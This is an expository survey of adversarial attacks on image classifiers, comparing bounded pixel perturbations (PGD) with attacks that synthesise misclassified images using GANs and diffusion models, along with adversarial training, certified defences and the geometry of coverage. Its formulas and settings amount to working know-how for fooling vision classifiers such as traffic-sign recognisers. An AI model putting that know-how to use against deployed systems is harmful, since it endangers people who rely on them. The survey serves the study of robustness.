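# Perturbative and synthetic adversarial attacks on neural classifiers: whether one can reproduce the other

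## What the two kinds of attack are, and what it would mean for one to reproduce the other

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, animals or traffic signs. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, or vector, with one number for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel in a colour picture). A classifier is therefore a function f from vectors to labels. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many parameters that training adjusts using labelled pictures. An adversarial input is one that the classifier mislabels but people label correctly.

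Research on adversarial attacks began in computer security. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Battista Biggio and colleagues, who evaded classifiers by adding a malicious change to the input, and to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Both groups slightly altered existing inputs. This is called a perturbative attack, which starts from a correctly classified input and may move it no more than a fixed distance.

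An attacker can also make a whole new input instead of altering an existing one. This is a synthetic attack. It usually involves searching a generative model (a network that turns a vector of numbers into a picture), and there is no original that the result must stay close to. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. Instead of putting stickers or graffiti on an existing sign, a vandal could make a new one, in a different font and size, that every driver would recognise but the classifier would not.

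Most of the field's benchmarks and all of its standard guarantees concern perturbative attacks. How much we can learn from them about synthetic attacks depends on whether a perturbative attack can reproduce what a synthetic attack does, and "reproduce" has several meanings.

### Norm balls and projected gradient descent

A limit on the size of a change needs a way of measuring size, which is what a norm provides. Take a toy picture of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

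x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90)

In one altered version of x, a = (0.25, 0.45, 0.75, 0.85), every pixel has moved by 0.05. In another, b = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80), a single pixel has moved by 0.10. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any one pixel, so a is at distance 0.05 from x and b is at distance 0.10. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it puts both at distance 0.10. The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 contains a but not b, while the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.10 contains both.

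The two norms differ much more on real pictures. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ bound for these pictures is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An attack that changes all 3,072 numbers by that much has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5. But the ℓ2 bound allows a change of 0.5 to a single number, which the ℓ∞ bound forbids, so neither ball contains the other.

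Both are small compared with the typical distance between images. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and the usual bound on a perturbation there is 4/255 in ℓ∞, which at 224 × 224 pixels allows an ℓ2 distance of at most about 6. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, puts the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130.

To find an error inside a ball, the attacker turns the machinery of training around. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and on the gradient of that loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The attack, as Nicholas Carlini explains in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses the same procedure but takes the gradient with respect to the input, then moves the input so that the loss goes up. The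 standard version is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In ℓ∞ one step of it is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, and the attack uses only the sign of each entry, which determines whether to brighten or darken that pixel. The step size α sets how much each pixel changes. If the step takes the picture outside the ball around the original, the projection Π moves it back in.

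Suppose the signs for the toy picture are (+, −, +, −), α is 0.03 and ε is 0.05. The first step gives (0.23, 0.47, 0.73, 0.87), which is inside the ball. If the signs stay the same, the second step gives (0.26, 0.44, 0.76, 0.84). Every pixel is now 0.06 from its original value, so the projection reduces each change to 0.05, which gives the picture a from before. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one step, of size ε.

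To test how thoroughly PGD searches the ball, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points inside the ball around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar values of the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that the ball might still contain an isolated, far worse input that PGD had missed. A failed PGD run is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the ball contains no error. PGD is still in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports ImageNet classifiers trained with three PGD steps and tested with a hundred, at the usual radius of 4/255.

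### The two sets of errors

Song and colleagues give each kind of adversarial input a formal definition. Both definitions use the classifier f and an oracle o, a function that returns the true label, meaning the one careful human judges would give. The oracle covers only a set O of legitimate pictures, those that look realistic to people. That excludes patterns of static that a classifier may confidently label "4" and nobody would call a digit. Given a starting set T, a norm and a bound ε, the perturbation-based adversarial examples are

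A_p = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

The compact chain at the end holds three separate conditions.

The equation f(x′) = o(x′) means that the classifier classifies the starting picture correctly. Without this condition, an attacker could pick a test picture that the classifier already misclassifies, change nothing, and count it as a successful attack.

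The equation o(x′) = o(x) means that the change preserves the true label. If an attack erases part of the loop of a 9 until people read a 4, and the classifier answers "4", the classifier has made no mistake. This condition is hard to check by machine, because no program computes o. Researchers have instead relied on the bound, assuming that x has the same label as a labelled picture close enough to it. Much of the appeal of small norm balls is that a computer can run and score the whole attack without new human judgement.

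The inequality o(x) ≠ f(x), finally, is the error itself.

A_p depends on the starting set T, usually a test set, as much as it does on ε. It consists of the errors near the particular pictures in T, so a larger T would give a larger A_p. A_p includes every such error, whether or not PGD would find it.

For the unrestricted adversarial examples, Song and colleagues keep the error condition and drop the rest:

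A_u = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

A_u is the set of all legitimate inputs that the classifier mislabels. Its definition involves no starting set, norm or bound, and A_u contains A_p. How an input was made does not matter either, so an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong belongs to A_u just as much as a picture synthesised to fool it. A synthetic attack is one way to find members of A_u, and it finds only those that its generator can produce.

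Without the bound, an image need not be close to a labelled one, so we can't assume it has the same label. A generator asked for a 3 may draw something that people read as an 8, or as no digit at all, so Song and colleagues had to show their synthesised images to human judges. A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that training has the same problem, that having someone label examples far from the labelled data is slow and expensive, and that human judgement may itself have adversarial examples.

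### Two defences built on the norm ball

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ the average, over labelled pictures (x, y), of the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change δ to a given picture. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding parameters for which even that change does little harm. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures, keeps the original labels and updates the parameters on the attacked versions, so the attacks change as the classifier does. In 2017 this gave a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained classifiers from a public leaderboard whose newest entries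 date from 2024. The best of them reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at the same bound, against a stronger set of attacks, and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The classifiers were less accurate on unattacked pictures than normally trained networks of the same or a similar design, with an average drop of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee robustness. As Brau and colleagues point out, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training pushes down a lower bound on the worst case, and a better attack may still succeed.

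A certified defence comes with a proof of robustness. A classifier is ε-robust at x if every input within ε of x gets the same answer as x, and a certificate is a radius for which the defender can prove this. One way to get a certificate is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant L, which caps how far its vector of scores can move per unit of movement in the input, then the certificate in ℓ2 is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.30, no change shorter than about 0.21 can alter the answer, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Other certified defences pass the network to a constraint solver, which is exact but very slow, or take a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture, which gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Certified defences are usually scored by the share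 of test pictures that are classified correctly and certified. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 81.7% on CIFAR-10, using generated training pictures, and 41.2% on ImageNet. Both figures are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is well below the 0.5 that researchers commonly use when they test robustness without proving it.

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct, so it can also rule out reaching a synthetic error by a perturbative attack. Suppose that a synthesised picture gets the wrong label with a certificate of radius 0.21. Every picture within 0.21 of it gets the same wrong label, so no correctly classified starting picture lies that close, and a perturbative attack with an ℓ2 bound smaller than 0.21 cannot reach it.

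### Three senses of "reproduce"

Somebody who asks whether perturbative attacks can reproduce synthetic ones may have any of these questions in mind:

1. Same inputs. Does every misclassified picture that a synthetic attack produces also belong to A_p, so that a perturbative attack could have arrived at that very picture?
2. Some error. Whenever synthesis finds an error, is there also an error near some ordinary input, though perhaps a quite different one?
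3. Same protection. If a developer trains a classifier to withstand perturbative attacks, does it withstand synthetic attacks as well? (One can also ask this the other way round.)

The answers can differ for the same classifier. Suppose the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 10, and the correct label for all of them is "stop sign". The starting set is the points 1, 2 and 3, and the perturbation bound is 0.5. The classifier errs from 3.4 to 3.6 and from 8 to 9, and a generator finds the point 8.5. No perturbative attack can reach 8.5, since the nearest starting point is 5.5 away, so the answer to the same-inputs question is no. But an attack starting from 3 can reach 3.4, so there is an error near an ordinary input, and either kind of attack would show a tester that the classifier is flawed. If the classifier erred only between 8 and 9, a perturbative attack would find no error, and both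 answers would be no.

It is harder to tell from the line what adversarial training protects against. Training around 1, 2 and 3 affects the classifier directly only up to 3.5, and may leave its errors on the far stretch unchanged. It may also correct them, because a network that changes its behaviour in one region often changes it elsewhere. The defence would then work against an input that the attack could never have reached.

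If the answer to the same-inputs question is yes, so is the answer to the some-error question, because a synthesised error that belongs to A_p is itself an error near an ordinary input. Neither answer settles the protection question, because both concern one fixed classifier, whereas training produces a new one, with a new A_p and a new A_u. Protection follows by logic alone in one case, when every picture the generator can produce lies within ε of a starting picture with the same true label, and the new classifier is both correct and ε-robust at all those starting pictures. It must then label every generated picture correctly. These conditions are hard to meet with a test set when the balls have radius 6 and the pictures are 130 apart.

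## How an attack synthesises an input from scratch

The definition of A_u contains no starting picture, but a search for its members still needs a starting point. Almost every possible list of pixel values looks like static, so an unbounded search over pixels would soon leave the set of pictures that look realistic to people. Song and colleagues confine the search to the output of a generator g, which makes a picture g(z, y) from a label y and a list of random numbers z, the latent code. If the generator were perfect, its outputs would be exactly the legitimate pictures, each with the true label y. An attacker could then, in principle, find every error of a classifier f by listing all pairs (z, y) for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. Real generators are imperfect and have far too many codes to try one by one, so the attack needs a search procedure and a way to check the results.

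### Training the generator

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. ("Adversarial" refers here to this contest, not to attacks on classifiers.) One is the discriminator d, which gives each picture a score. Its training raises the scores of real pictures and lowers those of generated ones, while the generator's training raises the scores of its own output. A plain GAN offers no control over what the picture shows. Song and colleagues therefore used an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, which has a third network c that predicts labels. Writing c(y | x) for the confidence that c assigns to label y, the generator trains to make the average of

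d(g(z, y)) + log c(y | g(z, y))

as large as possible over random codes and labels. The first term rewards realism. The second rewards a picture that shows what the label asked for.

They did this for three datasets: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier sorts into female and male). They trained the generators on all available images, including the test sets, because they assumed an attacker could obtain plenty of images. They trained the classifiers under attack only on the training sets.

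### The search and its three losses

From here on all the networks are fixed and only the code changes. The attacker picks a source label, which people should see, and a target label, which the classifier should return. Suppose these are "3" and "8". The attacker draws a random code z⁰, with each of its m entries from a standard normal distribution, and then looks for a nearby code z that minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

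L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0 )

L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source))

and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

L₀ is small when the classifier is confident that the generated 3 is an 8. Without it, the search would produce an ordinary sample from the generator, which a good classifier nearly always labels correctly. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can replace L₀ with a version that targets whichever wrong label the classifier currently gives the highest confidence.

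L₁ keeps the code near its random starting point. Each entry can move by up to ε without penalty, and L₁ penalises any movement beyond that, so the limit is soft. (This ε is a distance between codes, not between pictures.) Take a code of two numbers, z⁰ = (0.30, −1.20), with ε = 0.1 and λ₁ = 50, the settings that Song and colleagues used in one of their MNIST attacks. Moving to (0.36, −1.45) changes the first entry by 0.06, which is within ε, and the second by 0.25, which exceeds it by 0.15. L₁ averages the excess over the two entries to give 0.075, and multiplying by λ₁ gives a penalty of 3.75. If the move raises the classifier's confidence in "8" from 2% to 90%, L₀ falls by about 3.81, slightly more than the penalty. The term is there to keep the pictures varied. Without it, the search might arrive at the same picture for each class whatever the starting code. Codes far from the ones seen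 in training may also give poor pictures.

L₂ penalises codes whose pictures the auxiliary classifier c no longer classifies as the digit the attacker asked for. Without this term, an attacker who wants a 3 that f misreads as an 8 may get an actual 8, because a generator pushed towards an unusual code can draw the wrong digit. L₂ helps only if c and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesise. If both networks would misread some genuine 3 as an 8, L₂ steers the search away from it, though it is exactly the kind of error the attacker wants. Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 100 for house numbers and faces but to zero for every attack on MNIST. The only safeguards on the label during the MNIST searches were therefore the generator's own training and the pull towards z⁰.

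The attacker minimises the sum by taking 100 to 500 gradient descent steps on z, computing each gradient by backpropagating through the classifier and then the generator. If the classifier gives the final picture the target label, the attack returns that picture. Otherwise, the attacker draws a new z⁰ and starts again. Like PGD, the attack requires full access to the classifier, but the attacker doesn't supply a picture.

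### Adding a pixel perturbation to the synthesised picture

A generator cannot produce every legitimate picture, so a classifier may have errors close to the generator's range but just outside it. To reach some of these, Song and colleagues add a small adjustable pattern to the output:

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

Here τ has one entry per pixel, and tanh keeps each entry between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε_attack. The search now adjusts z and τ together, so the attacker perturbs the image while synthesising it. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the bound was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two datasets. The method assumes that changes of this size don't alter the true label.

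This variant also includes the ordinary perturbative attack as a special case. In that case, a lookup table replaces the AC-GAN, and the code is the number of a picture in the test set, so the generator returns real test pictures unchanged. λ₂ is zero, and λ₁ is so large that the code cannot move from its starting value. This leaves a search for a bounded pixel change to a given test picture, with an objective much like PGD's. A synthetic attack with a pixel term can therefore reproduce a perturbative one, given a suitable generator. The construction does not show that a perturbative attack can reproduce a synthetic one, which is the question here.

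### Finding the true label

Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check whether people see a synthesised 3 as a 3. Five workers judged each picture, and the majority vote counted as the true label. Each worker saw ten pictures at a time, with a button under each picture for every possible label and one marked "N/A" for pictures that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. Without the "N/A" button, workers would have had to label a meaningless scrawl as some digit, and it might have passed as a 3. To test the procedure, the team also ran it on real MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

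The search repeats until the classifier gives a wrong answer, so every picture it returns fools the classifier. The success rate is instead the share of those pictures that people vote to place in the source class. In an attack on one certified classifier, workers accepted 96.8% of the intended 8s but only 48.3% of the intended 1s. More than half of the intended 1s were therefore not evidence against the classifier, because people didn't see a 1 either.

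The workers also often disagreed. All five chose the same label for roughly half of the synthesised pictures, though the share varied by collection (about 55% for the faces). If three workers call a picture a 3 and two do not, it still counts as a clear error when the classifier calls it an 8. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because workers find them less ambiguous than clothing or the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

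They also offer a theoretical reason to expect most of the pictures to be legitimate. Suppose a linear map has m inputs and n outputs, and its weights are random, independent and at most K in size. If every input changes by at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

εKm + 4εK √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n )

This limit grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, whereas an MNIST classifier turns 784 pixels into ten scores. A small change should therefore disturb the classifier more than the generator, and when the two disagree about a label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. But this is only an upper limit on the disturbance, and it assumes that the weights are independent, which isn't true of a trained network. Song and colleagues call their assumptions strong.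 The votes they collected from workers are better evidence. Workers accepted more than 80% of the pictures for every digit except 1.

### Training a generator to produce errors directly

Searching is slow because each picture needs its own optimisation, and often several restarts. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, moved the work into training. They first trained an ordinary class-conditional GAN, whose generator can be called G_original. They then made a copy, G_attack, and continued training the copy against one particular classifier f, minimising αL_a + βL_d with

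L_a = average over z of H( f(G_attack(z, y)), y_target )

L_d = average over z of ‖ G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y) ‖₂

H is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier returns the target label, and ρ is a small amount of random noise. L_a serves the same purpose as L₀ in the AC-GAN attack. L_d keeps the copy's picture close to the one the original generator makes from the same code. Without L_d, the copy could satisfy L_a by learning to produce real 8s, or patterns that only the classifier labels as 8.

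The AC-GAN attack by Song and colleagues keeps the generator fixed and searches for an unusual code. AT-GAN changes the generator's weights, so any random code will do. Making a thousand adversarial MNIST digits took 0.2 seconds with AT-GAN, 1.8 seconds with PGD and at least two and a half minutes with the AC-GAN search. These times exclude AT-GAN's training, which the attacker has to repeat for each new classifier, whereas the AC-GAN attack can use the same generator against all of them.

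AT-GAN does synthesise from scratch, since it uses no real picture after training, but L_d still constrains its examples, which Wang and colleagues call "non-constrained". They point out that if β becomes very large, the objective resembles that of a perturbative attack, with the original generator's output as the starting picture. The two-stage design also relies on an assumption, which the paper does not test, that every adversarial example lies within ε of some benign one. If that were true for a small ε, it would strongly support answering yes to the same-inputs question, at least for an attacker whose starting set contained all those benign pictures.

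The AT-GAN paper also points out that satisfying an auxiliary classifier does not make a picture look realistic to a person, which is why the AC-GAN attack needs human judges. The paper's evidence of realism is a display of samples, with the unrealistic ones marked, and a two-dimensional map on which AT-GAN's digits form separate clusters by class, as real digits do. Such a map describes the pictures as a group, but it cannot show whether a person would read a particular one as a 3.

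### Diffusion models

Later attacks mostly use diffusion models in place of GANs because they generate better images, as *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) explains. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a real picture x₀ is mixed with random noise η,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, and the network learns to estimate η from xₜ. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. A class label or a line of text, given to the network as a further input, determines what kind of picture emerges.

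A GAN produces an image in a single pass, so an attacker who leaves the weights alone can only change the latent code and try again. A diffusion model produces an image over many steps. The attacker can intervene at every step, and the steps that follow tend to remove whatever looks unnatural. The attacker can start from pure noise, or add some noise to a real image and steer the model as it removes that noise.

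*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) can work with or without a reference picture. After each denoising step, it runs a short PGD attack on the partly denoised picture, inside an ℓ2 ball smaller than the noise the model handles at that step. The PGD attack stops as soon as the classifier errs, and the result goes to the next denoising step. Without a reference picture, the process starts from random noise, which makes the attack synthetic. On CelebA, AdvDiffuser took 12.8 seconds per face, against 23.6 for the AC-GAN attack. Its faces were also closer to real ones, scoring 8.4 against 15.6 on the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones (lower is better).

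AdvDiffuser can also take a reference picture and compute a mask of the regions that matter most to the classifier's correct answer, usually the main object. At every step it blends a suitably noisy copy of the reference picture into those regions, so the object stays roughly the same while the surroundings change. This version of the attack therefore does not start from scratch, even though its first input is noise.

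A second approach, called AdvDiff, adds the classifier's gradient to the denoising direction. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, explain the derivation. Let y be the class that people should see and ỹ the class that the classifier should return. If the two are independent once the picture is given, the probability of all three together factors into p(y | x) · p(ỹ | x) · p(x). Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

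∇ log p(y | x) + s · ∇ log p(ỹ | x) + ∇ log p(x)

The first and last terms come from the diffusion model and move the sample towards a realistic picture of y. The middle term comes from the classifier under attack, and the attacker sets its strength s. The terms have much the same roles as the losses in the AC-GAN search. Fresh noise for each picture supplies the variety that L₁ was meant to protect.

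AdvDiff starts from pure noise and needs no real picture. But when Collins and colleagues compared its outputs with those the model produced without the classifier's term, the two differed only by a small perturbation. They suggest this is because an ordinary classifier makes errors very close to most natural pictures, and following its gradient leads to the nearest error. So an attack that synthesises its input can in effect be a perturbative attack on the picture the model would otherwise have generated.

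NatADiff is their attempt to get further away. It makes two main changes to the guidance. The first is to average the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the current picture. Small perturbations tend to stop working when a picture is rotated, cropped or shifted, so averaging weakens the pull towards them. The second is to steer the diffusion model itself towards a mixture of the two classes. Write v_y for the change in the network's noise estimate when it receives the prompt "burger", and v_both for the change when it receives "banana and burger". NatADiff uses the estimate

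ε(xₜ) + (1 − μ)ω · v_y + μρ · v_both

where ε(xₜ) is the estimate with no prompt, ω and ρ set the strength of the two prompts, and μ sets the share of the mixture. The aim is a picture that people still call a burger but that has enough of a banana about it to mislead the classifier. If a run fails, the attack increases μ and s and tries again. Each picture takes about 103 seconds.

The mixture brings back the labelling problem. As Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate across nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%. But at high values some pictures contained both objects, and in others the banana had replaced the burger, so "banana" was the right answer. Because this success rate counts every answer other than the requested class, it can rise even when the attack fools the classifiers less often. Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2 after inspecting the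 pictures by hand.

### Attacks in 2026

The attacks of 2026 differ mainly in where and how they interfere with the denoising. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes some methods that reweight each denoising step by the classifier's scores and others that alternate PGD steps with a diffusion step that makes the image look more natural. Researchers still commonly define unrestricted adversarial examples as new inputs made from scratch, as the paper on LiDAR images does, but two recent attacks called "unrestricted" begin by loading a real photograph.

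Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, encode a clean picture in their diffusion model's compressed space. They carry it partway towards noise, add a learned perturbation to its coarse, low-frequency components, and denoise it again. Their main contribution is to make this process exactly reversible, so that the intermediate steps can be reconstructed instead of stored. Memory use then stays constant however far towards noise the attack goes. Earlier attacks of this kind often went only about a tenth of the way, because the gradient calculation needed more memory with every step.

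Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, also begin with a clean photograph. They run the last five of twenty denoising steps backwards to find a noisy version from which the model can rebuild the original, then run them forwards again, adjusting the compressed picture after each step. Unlike the attacks above, theirs needs no gradients. It submits trial pictures to the classifier, at most 360 or 720 per image in the main settings, and uses the returned probabilities to work out a useful direction for the adjustments.

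Both attacks start from an existing photograph, and without any perturbation they would return that photograph or something very close to it. They are unrestricted only in that the finished picture has no fixed pixel bound. Among the attacks Chen, Cheng and colleagues test, only NatADiff synthesises its pictures from scratch, and they note that these pictures have no clean original to compare with.

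Without a pixel bound, an attack may change a labelled photograph so much that its label is no longer correct. One version of the attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues steers each denoising step towards the classifier's second choice. On a standard ImageNet classifier, this guidance alone had little effect, leaving accuracy at 85.2%. Adjusting only the compressed picture reduced accuracy to 20.8%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 14.2%. But strong guidance can also introduce visible features of the competing class, as Collins and colleagues found with large mixtures. Chen, Cheng and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the original class as the prompt and searches only for a small change to its numerical encoding. This gave nearly the same accuracy, 13.9%, with less loss of image quality.

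## Which synthesised inputs lie within reach of a small perturbation

A successful synthetic attack returns a legitimate picture x with o(x) ≠ f(x), so x is in A_u. A perturbative attack could have produced the same picture only if x is also in A_p.

The inclusion in the other direction always holds, so every perturbative example is also an unrestricted one. Suppose x is in A_p. By definition, x is in O and some x′ in T satisfies f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x). A_u requires only that x be in O and that o(x) ≠ f(x), so x is in A_u. The proof does not depend on the norm, ε or which pictures are in T.

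The lookup-table version of the attack by Song and colleagues shows the same relation between the two searches. Starting from a test picture x_z, it minimises

−log f(y_target | x_z + ε · tanh(τ))

over τ. Each pixel can move by any amount smaller than ε. To raise a pixel from 0.20 to 0.23 with ε = 0.05, the attack needs tanh(τ) = 0.6, or τ ≈ 0.69. The search therefore covers the same ℓ∞ ball as PGD, apart from its outer surface.

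### When the converse holds

For a synthesised error to belong to A_p, there must be a suitable starting picture nearby. Let C_y be the pictures in T that have true label y and that the classifier labels correctly, and let

r(x) = the distance from x to the nearest picture in C_o(x)

A picture x in A_u belongs to A_p exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. If r(x) ≤ ε, the nearest picture in C_o(x) meets every requirement for a starting picture, because it is in T, is close enough to x, has the same true label as x, and is classified correctly. Conversely, any starting picture allowed by the definition of A_p must be in C_o(x) and within ε of x, so r(x) ≤ ε. A perturbative attack can therefore reproduce everything a synthetic attack finds only if ε is at least the largest r(x) among the synthetic attack's pictures.

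Closeness to the original picture does not by itself make a synthesised input a perturbative adversarial example, because its true label may be different. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows two changes of the same ℓ2 size to ImageNet pictures, one imperceptible and the other altering the picture's meaning enough to require a new label.

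Membership of A_p also means only that some permitted perturbation leads to x. An attacker who already has x can find that perturbation by subtracting x′ from x. PGD starts from x′ without access to x, so it may well stop at a different misclassified input in the same ball.

### Starting set, bound and norm

Suppose each image has two pixels. The starting set T contains s₁ = (0.20, 0.30) and s₂ = (0.60, 0.70), both 3s that the classifier labels correctly. A synthetic attack returns p = (0.26, 0.34) and q = (0.45, 0.50), which people read as 3s but the classifier labels as 8s. The perturbation bound is 0.10 in the ℓ∞ norm.

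The picture p differs from s₁ by 0.06 in one pixel and 0.04 in the other, so r(p) = 0.06 and a perturbative attack can reach it. The picture q is 0.25 from s₁ and 0.20 from s₂, so r(q) = 0.20 and no perturbative attack starting from this T can reach it within this bound.

Adding a third picture to T, s₃ = (0.45, 0.42), would bring q within reach, because s₃ is only 0.08 from q. This works only if s₃ is a 3 that the classifier labels correctly. If the classifier labels it an 8 too, s₃ is an ordinary test error and can't serve as a starting picture, so q stays out of reach. Raising the bound to 0.20 would also bring q within reach without a new picture, but a larger change is more likely to alter the true label.

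In ℓ2 the distances are r(p) ≈ 0.072 and r(q) = 0.25, so with a bound of 0.07 an attacker can reach p in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2. For an image of n numbers, the ℓ2 distance is between 1 and √n times the ℓ∞ distance. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, so the ℓ∞ distance alone leaves the ℓ2 distance very uncertain.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, work out a case in which the choice of norm decides whether an attacker finds anything. The inputs of one class lie on a sphere and those of the other on a larger sphere around it. Take radii of 1 and 3. In ℓ2, the safest boundary between the classes is the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 away from both. The safest boundary in ℓ∞ is a different surface. Directly above the north pole of the inner sphere, its height Δ is half the side of a cube that rests on the pole and touches the outer sphere with its top corners:

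(d − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 9

where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 500 this gives Δ ≈ 0.12. A classifier with this boundary has no error within 0.04 of the data in ℓ∞, but it has errors just over 0.12 away in ℓ2. An attacker with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 would find them, and one with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.04 would not.

The starting set T can matter even more than the norm. At one extreme, T contains every natural picture, and r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest natural picture of its class that the classifier gets right. AT-GAN's assumption about benign pictures amounts to r(x) ≤ ε for this T, provided that the classifier gets those pictures right. An attacker could also add a generator's ordinary output to T. That would bring AdvDiff's errors within reach, even with no test picture nearby, if the bound allows the small perturbation that Collins and colleagues observed.

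### How much of the surrounding space a finite sample covers

Real starting sets are finite, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the manifold hypothesis to measure how much they leave out. This hypothesis holds that natural inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. For example, photographs of one object from a moving camera vary in only a few ways, however many pixels they have. The surface is called the data manifold M. It has dimension k, and the whole space has dimension d. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has k = 2, d = 3 and codimension 1.

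The ε-tube around M is the set of all points within ε of it. If T contained every natural input, a perturbative attack could search the whole tube. An attack that starts from a finite sample X can search only the balls of radius ε around the points in X. For ℓ2 distance, Theorem 5 of the 2018 paper gives an upper limit on the share of the tube's volume that these balls cover.

The derivation compares two volumes. A d-dimensional ball of radius ε has volume V_d · εᵈ, where V_d = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The balls together therefore fill at most

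|X| · V_d · εᵈ

and they fill less if they overlap. For the tube, imagine a disc of radius ε at each point of M, perpendicular to M and with d − k dimensions. For the sheet of paper, each disc is a short line through the paper. If ε is small enough that the discs do not run into each other, the tube's volume is at least

V_(d−k) · ε^(d−k) · vol(M)

where vol(M) is the k-dimensional size of the manifold, such as the area of the sheet. (This is for a flat manifold. Curvature adds a correction that shrinks as the codimension grows.) Dividing the ball volume by the tube volume gives

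covered share ≤ [ π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) ] · εᵏ · |X| / vol(M)

For large d, the factor in square brackets is close to (2π/(d − k))^(k/2). If the manifold, the sample and ε are fixed, the covered share therefore falls to zero as the codimension grows.

For a two-dimensional manifold the bracket is exactly 2π/d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a dataset of this kind, in which each class is a flat square of side 20 and the two squares are parallel, 2 apart. The training set has 450 points on a regular grid, the squares have a total area of 800, and ε is 1. The bound is then

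(2π/d) · 450/800 ≈ 3.5/d

The balls cover at most 29% of the tube when the codimension is 10 (d = 12), and at most 0.7% when it is 500 (d = 502). When the codimension is 1, the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the coverage.

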